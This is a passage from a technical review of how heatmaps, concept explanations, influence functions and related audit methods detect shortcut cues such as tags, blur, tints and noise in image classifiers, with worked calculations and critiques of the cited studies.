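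A more cautious explanation is that a heatmap combines a weak response to what the model uses with a strong response to how the image looks. Both responses brighten the correct region when the cue is a tag, but the response to appearance darkens a blurred region and can hide the response to what the model uses. If so, a method could be equally sensitive to reliance on both cues and still pass one test and fail the other. Checking this would require heatmaps of the same blurred images from spurious and normal models, with a score such as Attr% that doesn't penalize texture. If the blurred area is dark for both models but less dark for the spurious one, the heatmaps contain evidence of the shortcut that a person looking at only one model would not see.

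## Concept explanations, training examples and human judges

The heatmap tests don't show whether blur is hard to detect or only hard to display in a heatmap. Concept explanations and training-example explanations help answer this because they don't score pixels. If display were the only difficulty, both should detect blur about as well as they detect a text tag.

### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user collects images that show a concept $C$, such as radiographs with a hospital tag, and a set of random images. The user then chooses a hidden layer $l$ of the network, records its activations $f_l(x)$ for every image $x$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ has length 1, is perpendicular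 to the classifier's boundary and points toward the activations of the concept images.

The next step measures how the score for class $k$ responds when the activations move a tiny distance along this vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

Here $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations of layer $l$ into the class score. If $S$ is positive, a small step toward "tagged" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. For example, if a step toward "tagged" raises the pre-puberty score for 170 of 200 pre-puberty radiographs, the TCAV score is 0.85.

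A linear classifier can find a boundary even between two random sets of images, so one high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, this test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras.

The score depends only on the sign of $S$, as Kim and colleagues point out. A model that depends heavily on the tag and a model that barely responds to it can both score 1.

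### A tint as a concept

None of these steps refers to a place in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that a concept can be encoded across the whole image. Color also seems to be an easy concept for the linear classifier. Kim and colleagues found that the classifier separated colors accurately at every layer, while its accuracy for objects improved only in the later layers. Their results also confirmed that "red" matters for classifying fire engines.

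The redness detector from the tint calculation shows how this could work. Suppose its hidden layer has two units, mean red $R$ and mean green $G$, and the class score is $R$. The tint adds 0.1 to $R$ and does not change $G$. If the concept vector points along $R$, then $S = 1$ for every image and the TCAV score is 1, with no photographed object to confound the result.

But the linear classifier may learn a different direction. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than 0.1, and brightness moves $R$ and $G$ together, so $R - G$ separates tinted from untinted photographs better than $R$ does. The vector is then roughly $(0.71, -0.71)$. The redness detector still gets a positive $S$ of 0.71. A detector whose score is $R + 2G$ gets $0.71 - 1.42 = -0.71$, so its TCAV score is 0, even though the tint raises both detectors' outputs by 0.1.

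Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, report that concept vectors from linear classifiers have this weakness, and describe an alternative called Pattern-CAV. The weakness may affect vectors for blur more than vectors for a hospital tag. Few ordinary radiographs contain anything like a tag, so the classifier has little natural variation to cancel out, whereas fine detail varies from one radiograph to the next. This is a conjecture, but repeating a blur experiment with Pattern-CAV would test it.

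### Naming the tag, the stripes and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran TCAV on their hand-radiograph models. They tested the planted cues alongside six concepts that a radiologist would consider when judging bone age: three groups of finger joints, the radius, the ulna and the wrist. A radiologist annotated the images. The researchers used 325 images for each concept and fitted each linear classifier 100 times.

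They compared models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. When they tested the cue itself as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, the test couldn't distinguish spurious models from normal ones for any of the cues. An engineer who tested only the six anatomical concepts would therefore get no warning about the tag.

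These results are harder to interpret than the heatmap scores. For heatmaps, K-SSD measures similarity to the correct answer. For TCAV, the paper counts a significant difference as a success, so the comparison is presumably with a normal model. The false-alarm result is also puzzling because that measure, by definition, compares a normal model with a spurious one. Finding no difference should therefore be a bad sign, but the paper takes it as evidence that TCAV raises fewer false alarms. A test may also find no difference because it has too little data.

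TCAV performed poorly on blur even though it was given the concept's name and examples of it, and the model had a spurious score above 0.85. If this result is right, it counts against the idea that heatmaps miss blur only because they have to show it visually.

Kim and colleagues had earlier reported a clearer success with a localized cue. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of captions replaced by random words. To find out what each network used, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every level of caption noise, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. But the researchers supplied both concepts, so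 they used TCAV only to compare two candidates they already knew about.

### Which training images mattered

Influence functions estimate how the model's loss on a test image would change if one training image were removed and the model retrained. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this old statistical technique to modern networks. In a shortened form of the notation used by Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, the influence of training image $z'$ on test image $z$ is

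$$I = g(z')^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on image $z$ with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. As *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts it in plainer terms, a positive score means that removing the training example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

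A simplification by Wang and colleagues shows what drives the ranking. If only the last layer counts and the matrix is left out, the influence becomes

$$(y-p)^{\mathsf T}(y'-p')\; x^{\mathsf T}x'.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the last-layer representations of the two images, $y$ and $y'$ are their labels, and $p$ and $p'$ are the predicted probabilities. For training images with the same label and errors, the ranking depends only on how similar their representations are to the test image's.

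Suppose the representation has one number for young bones and one for the tag, and only some of the pre-puberty training images have a tag. An untagged test hand is $(1, 0)$. Its dot product is 1 with both a tagged training hand, $(1, 1)$, and an untagged one, so the tagged images rank no higher than the untagged ones. A tagged test hand has dot products of 2 and 1, so the tagged images go to the top of the list. The engineer therefore has to choose a test image with the cue. The same arithmetic applies if the second number measures blur or a tint.

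The results fit this calculation. Adebayo and colleagues found that images with the cue made up a larger share of the top-ranked training images for spurious models, whether the cue was the tag, the stripes or the blur. Influence functions were the only one of their three kinds of explanation for which blur wasn't a clear exception.

The finding is weaker than it looks, because every training image of the cue's class had the cue and no other image did. A list full of blurred pre-puberty hands therefore can't show whether the model matched the blur or the bones. The list may even be reassuring, because spurious models scored higher on a common quality check, the identical class metric, which measures how many of the top training images share the test image's class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could give "illusory confidence".

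They also ranked the images for linear models trained to imitate each network's output, rather than for the networks themselves, because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. The linear models' outputs were fairly close to the networks' outputs, with a correlation of 0.87, but the linear models might respond to blur differently.

In this setting, an engineer with access to the training images could more simply look through them one class at a time. A tag on every pre-puberty hand and on no others would be hard to miss. Influence functions would be more useful when only some images have the cue, but this experiment doesn't cover that case.

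### Would people deploy the model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

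| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who were shown TCAV results rejected the spurious model. This result is plausible because a chart with a high bar labeled with the cue needs much less interpretation than a heatmap. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

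That conclusion is fair if the standard is whether participants rejected the spurious model outright, but the explanations weren't useless. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, while those who saw no explanation gave both models a median of 4. The paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. With influence functions, the median was 3 in all four conditions.

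The warning also doesn't seem to have made TCAV users better at telling the two models apart. Their median ratings for the two models were one point apart with or without it. The warning lowered both medians, moving the spurious model from neutral to rejected and the normal model from acceptable to neutral. Warned participants without an explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one, so the warning alone didn't help either. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this.

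The study provides little information about blur because the published medians don't separate the cues, and the paper claims success for TCAV only on visible signals, meaning the tag and the stripes. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

#### Backgrounds and captions

Adebayo and colleagues had run a smaller study with 54 people for their 2020 bird-and-dog paper. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and used the same five-point scale. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with Gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a sound model, it was 4 with Gradient and SmoothGrad and again 3 with Integrated Gradients.

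The 2020 paper says that participants did not convincingly reject the spurious model, partly because some still recommended it, but the 2022 paper treats the TCAV users' median of 2 as a rejection. The 2022 study has a control group and a significance test to support this, whereas the 2020 study compared three heatmap methods and had no group that saw only predictions. Still, the results for SmoothGrad in 2020 and TCAV in 2022 differ less than the two papers' conclusions do.

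When people gave their reasons in 2020, most said of the spurious model that its heatmap didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Even someone with no theory about backgrounds can see that something is wrong when the map highlights the scenery instead of the dog. With blur, people could easily miss the problem. If the map is dark over the blurred background and traces the edges of the dog, it looks like the map of a sound model.

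Participants were more decisive about models trained on mislabeled images, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they relied mostly on the models' wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps. A model with a shortcut predicts correctly while the test images still contain the cue, so its predictions don't reveal the problem.

Kim and colleagues showed fifty online workers heatmaps of their captioned pictures, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab network trained with accurate captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture. This error resembles the false alarms with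 the watermark on cats and dogs.

The workers in the experiment saw only heatmaps, and the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the right answer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people do better with TCAV. The comparison by Adebayo and colleagues is fairer because people had to interpret both kinds of explanation, and TCAV's advantage there was modest.

### Finding concepts without naming them

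In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the need to name a concept in advance. Their method, ACE, takes images of one class and cuts each one at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. It then removes outliers from each group and treats the group as a concept with its own TCAV score.

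ACE can find unexpected concepts. In an ImageNet network, the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. ACE's concepts also made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for human-labeled concepts.

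However, a jersey is an object, and ACE can only group image regions that its segmentation step isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this step on their planted cues, it isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

ACE might have found the tag despite the 25% figure. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 images per class and say that TCAV needs only 10 to 20 examples of a concept. A quarter of 50 images would provide about 12 tag segments, enough to form a concept if the clustering keeps them together. Adebayo and colleagues didn't run the remaining steps, so the test doesn't show whether ACE would have found the tag.

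Blur is a harder case, even if every segment has a perfect outline, because enlarging a small segment to the full input size smooths it and makes sharp and blurred segments look more alike. A tint over the whole class would appear in every segment. ACE would still group the segments into sky, wings and branches, all pinkish, and a person would probably name the groups after the objects.

#### Clustering the explanations

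Pahde and colleagues tested methods for discovering shortcuts on a planted cue that affects the whole image. They brightened some chest radiographs of patients with enlarged hearts and trained networks on them. They then applied LRP, the method from the cats-and-dogs test that passes the output score back through the layers. They used the scores of both the pixels and the hidden units, which don't correspond to fixed places in the image.

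The search for the shortcut used two methods. One was to group images that the network processes similarly, using SpRAy or a related method, PCX, which describes each group by a typical pattern of unit scores. The other was to map the units themselves and look for outliers. Grouping images made the brightness change easy to detect, but the change wasn't clearly visible on the map of units. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a cue that has no location in the image, even if nobody named the cue beforehand.

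Clustering ordinary heatmaps can miss a cue that has no fixed position, such as a ruler in skin images. Heatmaps of images with rulers didn't form a group, but the images did when Pahde and colleagues clustered them by the scores of hidden units. The map of units also had a cluster for a bluish tint that nobody had planted.

Someone still has to recognize what the members of a cluster have in common and decide whether it is a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual group may reflect a valid but rare medical sign. They also knew which radiographs they had brightened when they judged the plots. A doctor without that knowledge might attribute the same cluster to the patients' size or the severity of their disease.

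Their method also works only if some images in the class have the cue and others don't. They brightened a proportion of the radiographs, so the network could process the brightened and unchanged ones differently and the clusters could separate. Adebayo and colleagues put the cue in every image of the class, so grouping those images could not separate ones with the cue from ones without it.

An engineer who has found a few images with the cue can fit a concept vector to them, even if she can't name the cue, and then rank the other images in the dataset by how far their activations lie in that direction. Pahde and colleagues found that these vectors generally retrieve images with the cue better than single units do.

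#### Clustering the errors

InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, groups test images whose predictions the training data influenced in similar ways, then picks out the groups with low accuracy. For each of these groups, it lists the "opponents", the training images that most increased the errors. For example, when an ImageNet network mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, the main opponents were pictures of horned vipers.

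In the test with planted cues, every mid-puberty hand in the training set had an added tag, stripes or blur, while the test set had no added cues. For each cue, the method found two groups of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy. The worst group consisted of mid-puberty hands, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue. The result was the same for blur as for the tag.

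The design again ties the cue to the class, so the 80% figure could equally be described as the share of mid-puberty images. That is still a clue, because images of a class normally help the model recognize that class, and here they made the model worse at it. An engineer who noticed this would have good reason to compare the training hands with the test hands, and could then see the blur. The main results don't include a model trained on clean radiographs, which would show how often such groups appear without a shortcut.

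This method needs labeled test images without the cue, the reverse of what an influence ranking needs. If the test set comes from the same hospital, all its mid-puberty hands are tagged and the model makes no such errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data must contain the relevant kind of error, and that the user still has to infer which feature caused it.

#### Concepts inside the network

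Concept relevance propagation gives each hidden channel its own heatmap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) applies it to watermarks and band-aids, which are localized cues. Switching off the 20 filters that responded most to a watermark showed that these filters helped the network recognize safes but weren't essential.

Even when the cue is an object, a concept explanation may miss the property that matters. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes a real shortcut in children's hand radiographs, which contain letter "L" markings. The images are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, which makes the letter larger on the hands of younger children. A concept labeled "L" would identify the right object, but a user would still have to work out that its size indicates age.

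Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to find concepts. They rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Users usually interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it is strongest. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that this can mislead. In one late layer of a vision transformer, about 14% of the features they inspected were strongest somewhere other than the part of the image that caused the activation. A feature they call "Despair" was strongest on the floor in one picture, although spilled pills had triggered it.

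To find the cause, Han and colleagues apply an attribution method to the feature instead of the class. When they rebuilt images patch by patch and measured how quickly the feature recovered, this worked better than using the peaks. But they didn't plant any cues. For a tint, every patch could contribute to the feature, so the result would be another heatmap that highlights no particular region.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) provides the most direct evidence on whether people can use automatically discovered concepts to identify an appearance cue. The study used pictures of abstract animals built from blocks, with a planted color bias that predicted the label. Users had trouble interpreting the concepts and couldn't identify the relevant attributes, partly because the method presented each concept by highlighting a region, and an animal's color and shape occupy the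 same region.

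## Whether explanations carry a signal that people cannot see

People often fail to spot a shortcut in an explanation, but the explanation may still contain a trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by replacing the person with a machine-learning classifier, which receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS).

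### How the score works

The researchers split a set of images into three parts: 80% to train the models, 14% to train the classifier and 6% to test it. For each cue, they train 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starting weights, then set aside 30 of each kind. To train the classifier, they repeatedly pair an image with one of the other 140 models at random, generate an explanation and label it "spurious" or "normal". They test the classifier on explanations from the 60 models they set aside, so it can't succeed by memorizing the quirks of particular networks.

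The theory behind the score comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and normal models, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind produced an explanation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how much of that bit an explanation removes on average. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same mix of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never coincide. The classifier's average loss, in bits, is

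$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}} + K,$$

where $K$ is the extra loss that comes from errors in the classifier's probabilities. With perfect probabilities, $K$ would be zero and the loss would give the divergence directly.

In practice, the classifiers usually weren't good enough for this. The loss also has no upper limit, so a few large mistakes can dominate the average. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, for example, loses about 10 bits on that one explanation. Cardozo and colleagues therefore report accuracy, which is 0.5 at chance. A low score doesn't prove that the explanations carry no signal, because a better classifier might detect one.

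### Square, stripe and noise

The three cues were a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe, and Gaussian noise on every pixel. The researchers trained the models to rely on the cue as heavily as possible, so models that rely on it less might be harder to identify.

They used two collections of computer-generated images: dSprites, which has white shapes on a black background, and 3dshapes, which has colored solids in a colored room. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients. The training-example method, TracIn, estimates influence from gradients at several points during training. The concept method, Concept Model Extraction, predicts from a network's activations which concepts are present, so its results don't carry over directly to TCAV. The scores were:

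| Images and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, heatmaps | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 |
| dSprites, training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 |
| dSprites, concepts | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, heatmaps | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 3dshapes, training examples | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| 3dshapes, concepts | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

The 95% confidence intervals are within 0.04 of these values, so every score is above chance. Cardozo and colleagues describe a sharp drop for noise, which is true of heatmaps and training examples on dSprites. On 3dshapes, heatmap scores barely dropped, and training examples scored slightly higher for noise than for the square. Concepts scored highest for noise on dSprites, though the margin could be due to chance.

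The noise result matters because the cue has no location for Attr% to score or for a person to look at. Given a single heatmap, the classifier still correctly classified the model as spurious or not more than half the time.

The scores for different groups of images show where the drop on dSprites occurred. These are the heatmap results:

| Test image | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
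| Cue's class, without the cue | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.857 |
| Cue's class, with the cue | 0.902 | 0.958 | 0.872 |
| Another class, without the cue | 0.590 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Another class, with the cue | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.682 |

Noise scored about the same as the square in the first three rows. Nearly all the difference between them comes from the last row, which covers images of other classes with the cue added. If heatmaps did worse on noise simply because it has no location, the score should also have fallen clearly for noisy images of the cue's own class. The stripe did better than noise in every row, but the gap was again largest in the last one.

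Noise is also an unusual whole-image cue because it adds fine speckle everywhere, which is conspicuous on a black background. A tint leaves the picture's texture unchanged. The result shows that a heatmap can carry evidence of a cue that has no specific location, but not how strong that evidence would be for a tint.

### Why random heatmaps scored above 0.96

Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues, which compare heatmaps using SSIM. To test these measures, Cardozo's team made artificial heatmaps for models that rely on a stripe. The "ideal" heatmaps highlight the stripe, or the place where it would be, whenever it should matter to the spurious model, and otherwise highlight the shape. The "random" heatmaps are pure noise.

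| Artificial heatmaps | EDS | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

EDS correctly put the random heatmaps at about chance, but the three SSIM measures barely distinguished them from the ideal ones. This conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that two random images have an SSIM below 0.00023. Scores for real heatmaps also differ between the two studies. CCM for Integrated Gradients was between 0.24 and 0.39 in Adebayo and colleagues' tests on the tag and blur, but between 0.81 and 0.88 in Cardozo and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests used very different pictures, though, and two dSprites heatmaps could match simply because both are black over most of the image.

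A difference in scaling could explain the random scores. The two constants in the SSIM formula are normally $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible pixel values. For two unrelated noise images with the same mean and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the covariance is close to zero, and the formula reduces to roughly

$$\frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2 + C_2}.$$

If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\sigma^2$ is 1/12. With the correct range, $L = 1$, the SSIM is about 0.005. But if the software is set for pixel values from 0 to 255, $C_2$ rises from 0.0009 to 58.5, far larger than the other terms, and the same two images score 0.997. With the same setting, comparing a random heatmap with a correct one that is mostly black gives about 0.96. These figures are close to the 0.996 and 0.965 in the table.

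The match is some evidence of this mistake, but the mistake can't explain all of Cardozo and colleagues' scores. With $L = 255$, no two images with values between 0 and 1 can score below about 0.85, but the real heatmaps on 3dshapes had K-SSD scores of 0.64 to 0.68. Those heatmaps would need to have been on a different scale, perhaps as raw attribution scores with negative values. Running both groups' code on the same pair of random images would show whether scaling is the cause.

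Correcting the scale would give random heatmaps a K-SSD near zero, as they should have, but it would not fix CCM and FAM, where lower scores are better. Random heatmaps from spurious and normal models hardly resemble each other, so they would score almost perfectly on both measures despite containing no information about the model.

The other criticism, which doesn't depend on SSIM, is that Adebayo and colleagues' framework needs a different similarity function for each kind of explanation. In Cardozo and colleagues' version, for noise on dSprites, training examples had a K-SSD of 0.566 and concepts had −0.062, and nobody can tell from those numbers which did better. EDS puts them on one scale, at 0.795 and 0.744. But EDS compares how much a classifier can extract from the explanations, not how useful they are to a person, who may find a short list of concepts much easier to use than a heatmap.

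### What the classifier may have picked up

The most surprising result is that, on 3dshapes, the classifier was 98% to 100% accurate with heatmaps of images unrelated to the shortcut, which came from other classes and lacked the cue. Ideal heatmaps scored 0.492 on such images in the artificial test, because they highlight the shape for both kinds of model. The real heatmaps therefore contained information that the researchers' ideal ones lack.

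The ideal may be wrong. The absence of a square can be evidence too, so a correct heatmap may highlight the empty corner. This could also explain why 3dshapes was easier than dSprites. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight an empty corner on dSprites, where the background is black, but it can on 3dshapes, where the corner is colored. The score for the square on these images was 1.00 on 3dshapes and 0.590 on dSprites, which fits this explanation if the researchers used the usual black baseline.

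The two sets of models may also differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut. In Cardozo and colleagues' overview, the spurious models train on altered images and the normal models on clean ones. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images makes a network's gradient maps cleaner, whether or not the noise predicts anything. A classifier could learn to recognize this effect and get a high EDS without detecting any reliance on noise.

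A better control would be a set of models trained with noise on half the images of every class, like the balanced networks in the watermark experiment on cats and dogs. These models would see as much noise as the shortcut models, but it wouldn't help them predict the label. Cardozo and colleagues describe their normal models as having "learned to become invariant" to the cue, which sounds more like this design than like training on clean images. Their robustness checks varied the optimization procedure and the architecture, so they don't settle the question. Another useful test would be to run EDS on two sets of normal models, one trained on clean images and the other with noise on half of every class. If the classifier could tell the two sets apart, a high score would not be specific to shortcuts.

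Concept explanations also scored above chance on unrelated images, though their scores were lower, between 0.56 and 0.65 across both datasets. The researchers see no obvious reason for this and suggest that a shortcut in one class may change how a model represents features in the others. They may be right, but an engineer could learn from this only that something about the model is unusual, not what the shortcut is.

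#### The auditor's problem

Even if the signal comes entirely from the shortcut, an engineer with one finished model can't use EDS to find that shortcut. She would need to train the classifier on many spurious models with the same cue. She could make those only if she already knew the cue, and then she could test for it directly. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier needs "sufficient prior knowledge".

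The paper's title refers to unknown spurious correlations. Nobody tells the classifier where the cue is or what it looks like, but it can learn both from thousands of labelled examples. A fairer test of unknown cues would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a square or a stripe, then test it on models that rely on noise. If it still did well, an engineer could train it on her own cues and apply it to a model with an unknown one. The published scores all come from classifiers trained and tested on the same cue.

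The claim that people can't see the signal also needs more evidence. Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes heatmaps show nothing obvious that would identify the spurious models, but this is their own judgment and was not tested in a user study. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did poorly when they weren't warned about spurious signals, but they had no chance to practice on labeled examples. People who studied a few hundred labeled heatmaps might learn to recognize some of what the classifier finds.

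### Pooling heatmaps over a whole test set

EDS also evaluates each heatmap separately, but an engineer can make hundreds of heatmaps from the same model. At 71.7% accuracy, a majority vote over 25 heatmaps would be right about 99% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that produces one misleading heatmap is likely to produce more. Still, averaging many heatmaps may reveal a faint pattern that nobody would notice in a single one.

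*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test called OSCAR, which requires two reference models besides the audited one. Suppose the audited model classifies hair as blond or not, and the engineer suspects it uses gender as a shortcut. She trains a second hair classifier on data in which hair color and gender are roughly balanced, and a third model that predicts gender.

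She then makes heatmaps of every test image for all three models. She divides each heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. This gives one ranking per model. The final step asks whether the audited model resembles the gender model in ways that the balanced model doesn't explain. The engineer uses linear regression to predict each of those two rankings from the balanced model's ranking, and correlates what is left over:

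$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{gender}}).$$

For example, suppose the balanced model's ranking predicts that the chin will rank 60th out of 100 regions for both the audited model and the gender model. If the audited model ranks it 20th and the gender model ranks it 10th, the differences from the prediction are −40 and −50. Because these have the same sign, the chin raises the correlation. A map of each region's contribution to the correlation shows where the shortcut seems to be.

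Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair color and gender in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, they chose training sets of 10,000 images in which only 50 broke the pattern, such as blond men. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As they added more images that broke the pattern, the correlation fell and the models' accuracy on the worst-off group rose. They found similar results with a vision transformer and a different attribution method.

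The comparison with a balanced model is the most useful part of the design. Regressing on the balanced model's ranking removes much of the shared response to appearance that caused false alarms in the watermark experiment, and leaves the part that may reflect the shortcut. The simple correlation between the audited model and the gender or sex model was much less useful for detecting the shortcut, and on chest X-rays it hardly changed as the shortcut weakened.

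Achara and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could read gender or sex from the models' activations. For a ResNet-50 on the celebrity photographs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.982 for the most biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one, although the two models relied on the shortcut to very different degrees. A model's activations can therefore contain plenty of information about a cue that the model hardly uses. EDS avoids treating this information as evidence of reliance, because its classifier has to separate the kinds of model rather than detect the cue in an image.

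OSCAR probably overstates the statistical significance of its correlations. One of its tests shuffles the regions at random, which treats each region as independent evidence. But the default heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, whose maps are so coarse that neighboring regions on a finer grid partly duplicate each other. The correlation fell as the data became more balanced, which is better evidence than the p-values.

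#### What the engineer must already know

OSCAR needs only two extra models, compared with 200 for EDS. It also doesn't require the engineer to know which pixels reveal a person's sex, which helps with X-rays, where doctors might not know either. But she has to suspect that sex is the shortcut and have it recorded for enough images to train the two extra models. With those labels, she could compare the model's accuracy across groups, as Achara and colleagues do to confirm that their models have a problem. OSCAR mainly adds an indication of where the shortcut is.

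That indication is weaker when the cue is spread out. The contribution maps highlighted the lower face on the photographs but were more scattered on the X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest that the sex cue in X-rays is spread out, partly because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image, but they say this isn't certain, and nobody knows the right answer as they would in a planted-cue test.

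Achara and colleagues also tried to repair the models by reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR flagged. For the ResNet-50 on photographs, accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 21% to 75%. On X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for a second network, InceptionV3, it fell slightly. The X-ray results would be expected if the cue were everywhere, because reducing any region's influence would also remove real evidence. They suggest another explanation, that the fluid's location varies between patients.

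OSCAR might detect a tint but give the wrong location. Suppose the audited model and a model trained to predict the tint both measure average redness, and the engineer uses Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The tint adds the same amount to every region's score, so both models would still rank the reddest parts of the original photograph highest. If the balanced model relied on something else, the correlation would be high, and the engineer would correctly conclude that the audited model uses the tint. But the contribution map would mostly show where the photographs are usually red. A planted tint would be a good test of this, but Achara and colleagues used only attributes that occur naturally in the images.

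## Tints, intensity changes and image styles in other tests

Other experiments have planted bright lines, colors and artistic styles, and a few report better results than the tests on blur.

### Bright lines in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted one of three cues in X-rays of patients with the condition: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, unnaturally bright vertical lines, or a slanting occlusion across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of these X-rays, and never in those of healthy patients. The test images followed the same pattern, so the networks' test scores rose with the percentage and were almost perfect at 100%.

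The researchers applied five explanation methods to a ResNet-50: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates an altered X-ray that the network would classify differently. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. It generates a map for each disease and makes the prediction from that map with a simple logistic regression.

Their main score, confounder sensitivity (CS), is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution:

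$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of cue pixels and $T$ is the top 10%. They compute it only for images whose predicted class changes when they add or remove the cue. A second score measures the correlation between an image's heatmaps with and without the cue. It should be low, because the heatmap should change when the prediction does.

Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal on both scores, which the paper plots but does not list. SHAP was excellent on the tag but performed poorly on the bright lines. In the example images, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret. Guided Backpropagation had a similar CS whether or not the training images contained the cue. This resembles the false alarms for the watermark on cats and dogs.

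Sun and colleagues attribute SHAP's uneven results to the size of the cue, because a small tag is more likely to fit inside one of the patches that SHAP hides. Suppose an image is 224 by 224 pixels and SHAP uses patches of 32 by 32. A tag inside one patch scores 1 if that patch ranks near the top. Two lines that run the full height of the image cross 14 patches, or 29% of the image. Even if SHAP ranks those 14 above all the others, only about five fit into the top 10%, so the CS is about 0.35.

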